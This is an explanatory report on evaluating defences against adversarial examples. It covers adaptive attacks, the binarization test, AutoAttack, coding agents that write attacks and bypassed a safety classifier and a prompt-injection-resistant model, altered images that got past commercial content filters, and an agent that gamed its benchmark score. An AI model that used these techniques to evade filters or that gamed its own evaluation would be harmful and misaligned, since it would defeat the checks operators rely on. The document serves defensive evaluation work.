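Carlini and colleagues call an evaluation fundamentally flawed if it lacks an adaptive attack, meaning one designed to defeat the specific defence. They see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner included such attackers in a 2017 study only to show that some detectors failed even against them. They now regret not saying so clearly, and discourage others from citing the study to justify testing against unaware attackers.

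Product claims often depend on secrecy. Carlini and colleagues accept that a defender may keep a small amount of information secret, as in cryptography, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. This standard allows a defender to hide new random numbers generated for each input, but not to rely on a detection method that works only while attackers don't know about it.

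### Signs of a weak attack

A weak attack and a strong defence look the same in a results table. But a weak attack often gives itself away elsewhere in the paper, because some patterns of results are impossible for a good one:

- The success rate falls as the perturbation budget grows, as it did in RADAR's tests, even though a larger budget also allows every smaller change.
- The attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the change. An unlimited attacker could simply swap in a clean picture of something else.
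- A black-box or transfer attack beats the white-box attack, which usually means that the defence is masking its gradients.
- A single-step attack beats one with many steps.
- Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the main attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps still raises the success rate, so the attack had not finished. White-box attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at 8/255 usually finish within 100 or 1,000 steps, but a few defences have needed a million.
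- The attack on a randomised defence still fails after the tester fixes the random numbers. Without the randomness, the attack should work.

These comparisons are worth making image by image, because a black-box attack that does worse on average may still succeed on some images where the white-box attack failed. Each of those images shows that the white-box attack can be improved.

Testing against many attacks is not very reassuring if the attacks are all similar. The basic iterative method and PGD, for example, differ only in their starting point, so using both adds almost nothing. Testing only with the attack used in training is worse, because the model may have learned to mask its gradients against that attack.

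Carlini and colleagues warn against using their checklist as a pass-or-fail test. A useless defence could satisfy all of it, and Mądry's adversarial training, which has held up well, does not meet every item. The checks also depend on a defence's designers having run and published the right experiments.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, found a more direct way to test an attack. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack can find it. They call this the binarization test, because the altered model has only two classes. For each clean image, it works as follows:

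1. Make many slightly altered copies well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one copy exactly at its edge.
2. Run all the copies through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the activations.
3. Replace the last layer with a new one, trained to put the clean image and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
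4. Run the original attack, with its original settings, on the altered network.

The edge copy is an adversarial example by construction, because it is within the budget and gets a different label from the clean image. For a one-pixel image with a value of 100 and a budget of 8, the inner copies might lie between 94 and 106 and the edge copy at 108. An attack that finds no change of label between 92 and 108 has missed an adversarial example that is known to exist.

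The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and the pass mark is 0.95. The test leaves most of the defended network unchanged, so anything that hampers the attack on the real defence will probably hamper it here too. The researchers also rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the original layer's, because some attacks fail on very large or very small logits.

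If the test is so easy that random guessing finds the planted example about as often as the attack does, passing it is not evidence that the attack is strong. Zimmermann and colleagues advise starting with the hardest version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then comparing the result with random guessing. One defence had kept 32.32% robust accuracy against its designers' PGD attack, 8.16% against a version of PGD with automatic step sizes, and 0.71% against a third attack. As the researchers made the test harder, the first two attacks found fewer planted examples, while the third still found them all.

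**With a detector**, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the detector accepts the edge copies, so the attack must change the label without triggering the detector. If the detector rarely raises an alarm on this artificial task, an attack that ignores it could also pass. The inverted version therefore uses edge copies that the detector flags and reverses its verdict, so the attack must change the label and trigger the detector. An attack is unlikely to do this consistently unless it takes the detector into account. The attack's final score is the lower of its scores on the two versions.

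Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences, three of them detectors, and eleven of the original evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences. The remaining two had looked sound until then:

- Sarkar and others reported 60.15% robust accuracy, but their attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. Their code had let part of the network keep adjusting itself during the attack. With this fixed and 75 steps instead of 20, the attack scored 100% on the test and cut the defence's accuracy to 1% or less.
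- Yang and others reported 99% for a detector that examines a network's activations. Their attack ignored the detector, and scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. A new attack, which also made each image's activations resemble those of a clean image, scored 0.99 and cut the accuracy to below 12%, at a false positive rate of 5%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack was set to change the model's label even when that label was wrong, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test cannot detect this error because its two-class model never mislabels the clean image. In the other, random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time, and the researchers could not make the test harder.

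A failed test shows that the evidence for a defence is weak, but the defence itself may still be strong. All thirteen defences in the study were much weaker than reported, so the study does not show how often the test would fail an adequate evaluation of a strong defence. Four of the improved attacks failed the test even though they had broken the defences they targeted. One was the attack by Bryniarski and colleagues on the honeypot detector, which suggests that an even stronger attack on that detector exists.

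The test needs adapting for models without an ordinary last layer, such as deep k-nearest neighbours. For most other models, it is reasonable to expect a new detection paper to include the test, which would not have been difficult to run for most of the papers discussed so far.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Attacks are often weak because their settings are poorly chosen, and AutoAttack leaves the user almost nothing to set. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) built it from four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and, at intervals, halve the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and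 the fourth, Square Attack, needs no gradients. Each attack runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed, so the final score counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

One of the PGD versions uses a new loss that is harder to mask. With the logits in order of size, z₁ the largest and z₃ the third largest, and z_y the logit of the correct class, it is

−( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₁ − z₃ ).

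If the correct class has a logit of 7 and the others have 4 and 1, the loss is −(7 − 4)/(7 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged. The usual loss is computed from probabilities, so the same multiplication can reduce its gradient to zero, as defensive distillation did.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10%. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

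Croce and colleagues limit the RobustBench leaderboard to models that a standard attack can evaluate reliably. They exclude models that have zero gradients, produce random outputs or run an optimisation loop on each input. AutoAttack also raises a warning when its result looks unreliable.

AutoAttack isn't suited to testing detectors, because it searches only for a wrong label and does nothing to avoid detection. Adding an "adversarial" class to the model doesn't help, because AutoAttack would count a correctly flagged image as a successful attack.

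*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors caught nearly all images altered by AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. *Detecting AutoAttack Perturbations in the Frequency Domain* (2021) reports that the changes are hard to see but leave a systematic trace in the image's frequencies, the coarse and fine wave patterns that make it up.

The first of these papers concludes that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong, since a real system would detect its changes to the input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of image classifiers, repeats the criticism and uses FGSM and PGD instead, partly because AutoAttack reduced nearly every ordinary model to below 10% accuracy. But the attack was not set up to evade detection, so a high detection rate against AutoAttack shows only that the detector stops an attacker who doesn't know about it.

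### Letting AI agents write the attack

A detector therefore needs an attack designed for it, and designing one takes skilled work. Tramèr and colleagues read each paper for possible weaknesses, studied the code, wrote a new loss, chose a way to minimise it, and repeated the process with what they had learned. Getting a defence to run can take longer than attacking it. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding defences as testing them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-tested earlier defences for every ten that proposed a new one.

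*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) observes that simple algorithms such as PGD already break image defences far better than a person could by hand. But somebody still has to decide what the algorithm should search for. *AutoAdvExBench* tests whether a language model can make that decision. For the first version, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 implementations of real defences and 24 tidy ones from a course on attacking defences. An agent, a language model that can run code and edit files, gets the source code and 1,000 images. It succeeds if its altered images reduce the defended model's accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on the original images.

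The final version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), added stronger agents:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Success on the exercises was a poor predictor of success on real code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worse than its predecessor on the exercises but broke nearly twice as many real defences. Most of its failures came before the attack itself. It got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, made a single-step attack work on 13 and a full attack on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in TensorFlow 1, an obsolete framework, because the agents kept calling functions that TensorFlow 1 does not have.

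These attempts cost $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1, according to Carlini and colleagues. At $0.51 an attempt and a 13% success rate, breaking a real defence cost about $4, not counting building the agent and preparing the code.

Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are probably well out of date. Nobody seems to have published results on this benchmark for the models of late 2026, but related work on language models suggests the same. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents received more than 30 published attack methods and repeatedly wrote, tested and revised new ones. One target was an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, much as a detector does. The best new attack got past it on 80% of held-out requests, compared with 48% for the best published method. Against another model, trained to resist prompt injection, the best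 new attack succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after automatic tuning.

The agents mostly recombined existing methods and adjusted their settings. They did much worse without the collection of earlier attacks, so libraries of standard attacks are still useful for building new ones. Once one agent ran out of real improvements, it began to game its score, for example by trying many random starting points, and these gains disappeared on new targets. Automated testing therefore requires keeping some targets back to check the results. *Claudini* argues that a defence that cannot withstand this kind of automated attack cannot credibly be called robust.

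Testing a defence against adaptive attacks is a sensible minimum, but surviving them is weak evidence of strength, because the attacks themselves may be weak. *AutoDojo*, which generates its attacks automatically, raised the attack success rate against ProtectAI from 8.2% to 19.1% on one model but barely raised it against two other defences. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for AI agents, reports that AutoDojo hardly improved on the original attacks when used with a newer model. It therefore leaves this result out of its adaptive tests rather than counting it as a success for its defence. Results also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, automated attackers succeeded at most 1% of the time when only their first attempt counted, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time when they had 15 rounds and could learn from the responses.

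Anyone can confirm an agent's success by running the altered images through the detector, but its failure may just mean that it never got the code to work. Carlini and colleagues' 2019 advice to try new attacks first on defences already known to be broken partly addresses this. A buyer could give the same agent both the new detector and an old one that researchers have defeated. If the agent cannot break the old one, its failure against the new one is very little evidence that the new one is robust.

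## Running a detector in a deployed system

Suppose a service receives a million inputs, 100 of them attacks, and checks them all with a detector that has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 ordinary inputs, so only about 0.9% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

If b is the share of inputs that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is

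(true positive rate × b) / (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b)).

A perfect true positive rate would add only five correct alarms. Cutting the false positive rate helps far more, and so does a change in the number of attacks:

| Attacks per million inputs | False positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
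| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |

The same detector can therefore be nearly useless when attacks are rare and quite informative during a large attack. Operators rarely know b, the share of inputs that are adversarial, because their counts miss the attacks that evade the detector.

A second check on the flagged inputs can remove many false alarms. If it has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to the first detector's, about 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. In practice the mistakes are probably related, since an odd but harmless photograph may trigger both. The second check also makes evasion easier, because an attacker now needs to evade only one of the two.

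### Blocking, reviewing or logging

If the service blocks every flagged input, it refuses about 105 ordinary requests for each attack it stops. That is worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than about 105 times as much harm as a wrongly refused request. A bank checking identity documents might accept this, but a photo-sharing site probably would not. Attackers also learn at once from a block that they have been caught, and Feng and colleagues used this information to get past Blacklight.

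Human review spares ordinary users a refusal, but it takes staff time. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing 10,094 alarms to find 95 attacks takes about 336 hours, or 42 eight-hour days. Reviewers usually can't see the alteration itself, so they need to see the model's answer beside the image. They can then notice, for example, that the model has labelled a panda "gibbon". An attacker could also flood the reviewers with images that trigger alarms and send the real attack while they are busy.

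Logging is the easiest response to implement, but it does not stop attacks by itself. It lets the operator measure the false positive rate on real traffic before turning on blocking, and it gives investigators records to search after an incident.

### Where the detector sits

Seldon's *Deployment*, a worked example in the Alibi Detect documentation, runs detectors alongside the model. Seldon Core, the software that runs the model, sends a copy of each request to a message broker. The broker passes the copies to any detectors the operator has attached for outliers, gradual changes in the data or adversarial examples. Other components can store the detectors' results or turn them into alerts.

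All this happens asynchronously, so the detectors don't slow the model down, but an alarm may come after someone has already used the prediction. This delay is easier to remedy in a marketplace, which can take down a fraudulent listing a minute later, than with a lock that has opened for the wrong person. The detector for gradual changes in the same example waits for 5,000 requests before testing, which takes 83 minutes at one request per second.

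Seldon sets the adversarial detector's threshold so that 95% of clean images count as normal. At that setting, a service that receives a million clean images would get about 50,000 false alarms.

False alarms do much less harm if the library's autoencoder corrects flagged images instead of the system blocking them, because a clean image flagged by mistake still gets an answer, often the right one. In the example, rebuilding attacked CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy on them from almost zero to well over 80%, though the attacks had targeted only the classifier. Correction has to finish before the system answers, so the detector must run as part of each request, which adds a delay.

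### Who attacks deployed models

Most attackers seem to use much simpler methods than those in research papers. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that this is why security staff have given adversarial examples a low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no evidence of a real incident caused by adversarial examples.

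Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system looks for phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was unsure about some 9,000 samples, about 290 a day, which experts had to check by hand. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found evasion techniques that had been known for decades.

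They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing rather than an attack algorithm. Counting queries, as most attack papers do, leaves out the time people spend on an attack.

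None of this proves that gradient attacks don't happen. Victims may not notice them or may keep quiet, and Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)". But later work supports the same conclusion. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, mostly from the MITRE ATLAS collection, and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detectors, whose gradients and outputs outsiders normally can't access.

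Gmail is a partial exception, because an attacker could have computed the gradients. Its malware scanner uses a neural network called Magika to identify each attachment's file type, then sends the file to a specialised scanner for that type. Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Gmail was running the same version. This let Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, run a white-box attack on a production system, with Gmail's permission. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they made Magika misidentify it in 90% of cases, so that the wrong scanner would examine it. The 90% applies to Magika alone, but they also got samples past the whole pipeline.

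Google has since deployed a defence that Nasr and colleagues developed. Against it, a well-resourced attacker who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that the 50-byte limit is somewhat arbitrary. Malware doesn't have to look unchanged to a person, so an attacker can change thousands of bytes as long as the program still works.

Real attackers test their work against defences, even without gradients. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes an attacker uncovered in June 2026 who had built a malware laboratory run by AI agents. The agents looked for new techniques in security research, tried them against different security products and reported the results. They were testing ordinary malware rather than altered images, but the attacker was plainly aware of the defences. Such testing took a lot of human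 labour in the 2021 contest, and AI agents reduce that labour.

### Commercial systems that read images

Attackers may have more reason to use adversarial examples now that people ask AI systems whether a photograph is genuine or which product to buy. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting attack "AI authority laundering". The user sees an ordinary picture, but the model responds to something else, and its honest answer lends credibility to the attacker's claim. The attacker doesn't need to break the model's safety training or hide instructions in the image.

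To build such an image, the attacker alters a picture until several public image models represent it much as they represent a chosen target, which can be another picture or a piece of text. Commercial models represent images similarly enough for the effect to carry over. Zhang and colleagues used 15,000 steps of PGD and, in most cases, a budget of 8/255:

- **News photographs.** They altered eight pictures of well-documented events, including the Moon landing, to match the words "fake news", and asked each model five times whether the event was real. Claude Opus 4.6 called the events fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and a Gemini 3 image model 100%.
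- **Content filters.** Two commercial services flagged ten explicit images with more than 98% average confidence, but flagged none of the 100 altered versions. The Gemini model had refused every request to edit photographs of ten public figures. It accepted 86% of the requests after the alteration.
- **Shopping advice.** All the models tested preferred a $440 watch to a $50 one. After the researchers altered the photograph of the cheap watch to match a Rolex, all of them recommended it.

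The researchers chose the pictures and targets by hand, so the rates don't show how often an arbitrary attack would work. Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack because the models read the text. Disguising a medicine box took a budget of 32/255. With a budget of only 4/255, attempts to make a model identify one particular celebrity as another almost always failed.

Some evidence suggests that a detector could catch these images. When the researchers showed three of the models an original and its altered version and asked which one was manipulated, all three chose correctly, citing visible noise. But guessing between two images succeeds half the time, and a deployed detector sees only one. The researchers also did nothing to hide the noise beyond limiting its size.

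Searching the web is not an independent check either. Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. Zhang and colleagues are more hopeful about making models explain what they see, because the explanation can expose the attack. Grok, for example, recommended a pair of worn-out, unbranded shoes for their "Air Jordan styling". Zhang and colleagues also mention cryptographic signatures that tie a photograph to the camera that took it, which would establish an image's origin without the need to recognise every kind of alteration.

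### Patches on physical objects

An adversarial patch doesn't need to be subtle, so an attacker can print one and wear it in front of a camera. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven defences against such patches. An object detector is a network that finds people, cars and other things in a picture, not one that detects attacks. The patches in the main tests were meant to hide people from it.

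The researchers scored each defence by average precision, which is 100% when the network finds every person and draws no false boxes. Across eleven object detectors, the patches reduced average precision to 31%. SAC, which locates and removes the patch, raised it to 61%. PAD, which also removes patches, reached 76%, and NutNet, which uses a generative model to find them, reached 77%.

In the adaptive tests, where the attacker knew how each defence worked, SAC was easy to bypass but PAD was largely unaffected. Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's resistance to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise. This should worry a buyer, because the resistance may be gradient masking rather than real robustness.

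Two other defences, Zmask and Jedi, held up for a more reassuring reason. Zmask looks for unusually strong activations, and Jedi looks for unusually disordered pixels. Both features help a patch to work, so an attacker who suppresses them also weakens the patch. But these defences were less effective to begin with, with average precisions of 57% and 59%.

PAD would also be difficult to use. It takes about 30 seconds to process an image, and a camera recording 30 frames a second produces 900 more in that time. In tests with printed patches, it tended to misidentify people as patches and remove them from the image, and it performed worse than several defences it had outperformed on digital images.

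NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them. For an operator, whether the whole system still detects the person matters more than how often a defence finds patches.

Training on a wider range of patches helped, but unevenly. Against one type of patch absent from the training data, retraining on the researchers' collection raised average precision from 4% to 71% with SAC, but only from 18% to 22% with another defence, Adyolo.

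### A detector that stops only unaware attackers

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that such a detector is worth having because attackers with limited knowledge are more common than those with full knowledge, and a real attacker will take the easiest route to the goal. A defence therefore only has to make an attack take more effort than it is worth. Facebook's spam system, one of their case studies, works this way. Its first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries, and an attacker has to get past every layer. The system also delays its final decision, which makes it harder for attackers to learn from it.

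Detectors can also limit what attackers can do. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) evaluates black-box attacks on whether the altered images survive compression, avoid automatic detection and escape human notice. Existing attacks tended to do well on one criterion at the expense of the others, so a detector makes an attack harder even if it could not stop one alone. However, the paper also introduces an attack designed to balance all three.

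The argument from common attackers is incomplete because attackers who don't compute gradients mostly don't produce the kind of adversarial example that these detectors are designed to catch. Nothing suggests that a detector trained on FGSM images would flag a phishing page that uses a decades-old trick. A company worried about unsophisticated attackers should test a detector on what those attackers send, and may find that an outlier detector or a better-trained classifier helps more.

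Attackers can also learn about a defence with little effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can test images through a model's programming interface or a private social-media account before using one in public. If a defence stops 95% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 45 variants has a 90% chance that at least one will work. Monitoring queries can make this harder, but only if the attempts resemble one another. Filters on language-model prompts have shown the same weakness. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026), one detector caught 19 of 20 attacks at first and none after the attacker adapted to it.

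Carlini and colleagues don't accept tests against attackers who are unaware of the defence, because they are judging whether a paper has shown that the defence is robust. An operator has to decide whether a defence is worth its cost, so there can still be a case for cheap defences. An imperfect detector can be worth running on a shopping site that logs the detector's alarms and can refund a bad purchase. But it would be a mistake to use the same detector to justify removing a human check or letting a vulnerable model take actions that cannot be undone.

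### Advice from NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) warned when announcing an earlier edition of its guide to attacks on machine learning that developers have "no foolproof defense". The latest final edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), covers possible defences and the limitations NIST sees in some existing ones.

Hamin and colleagues (2026) published a draft of the new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, on 9 November and are taking comments until 18 December. It concentrates on attacks against AI agents and describes methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences" of attacks, which assumes that some will succeed. It provides a common vocabulary for future standards and practice guides but does not set requirements for detectors.

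In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems, supporting a "continuous-monitor-and-update" approach to AI security. Someone running a detector this way would check the false positive rate as the incoming data changes, repeat the adaptive tests when new attacks appear, and retrain the detector when the model behind it is replaced.
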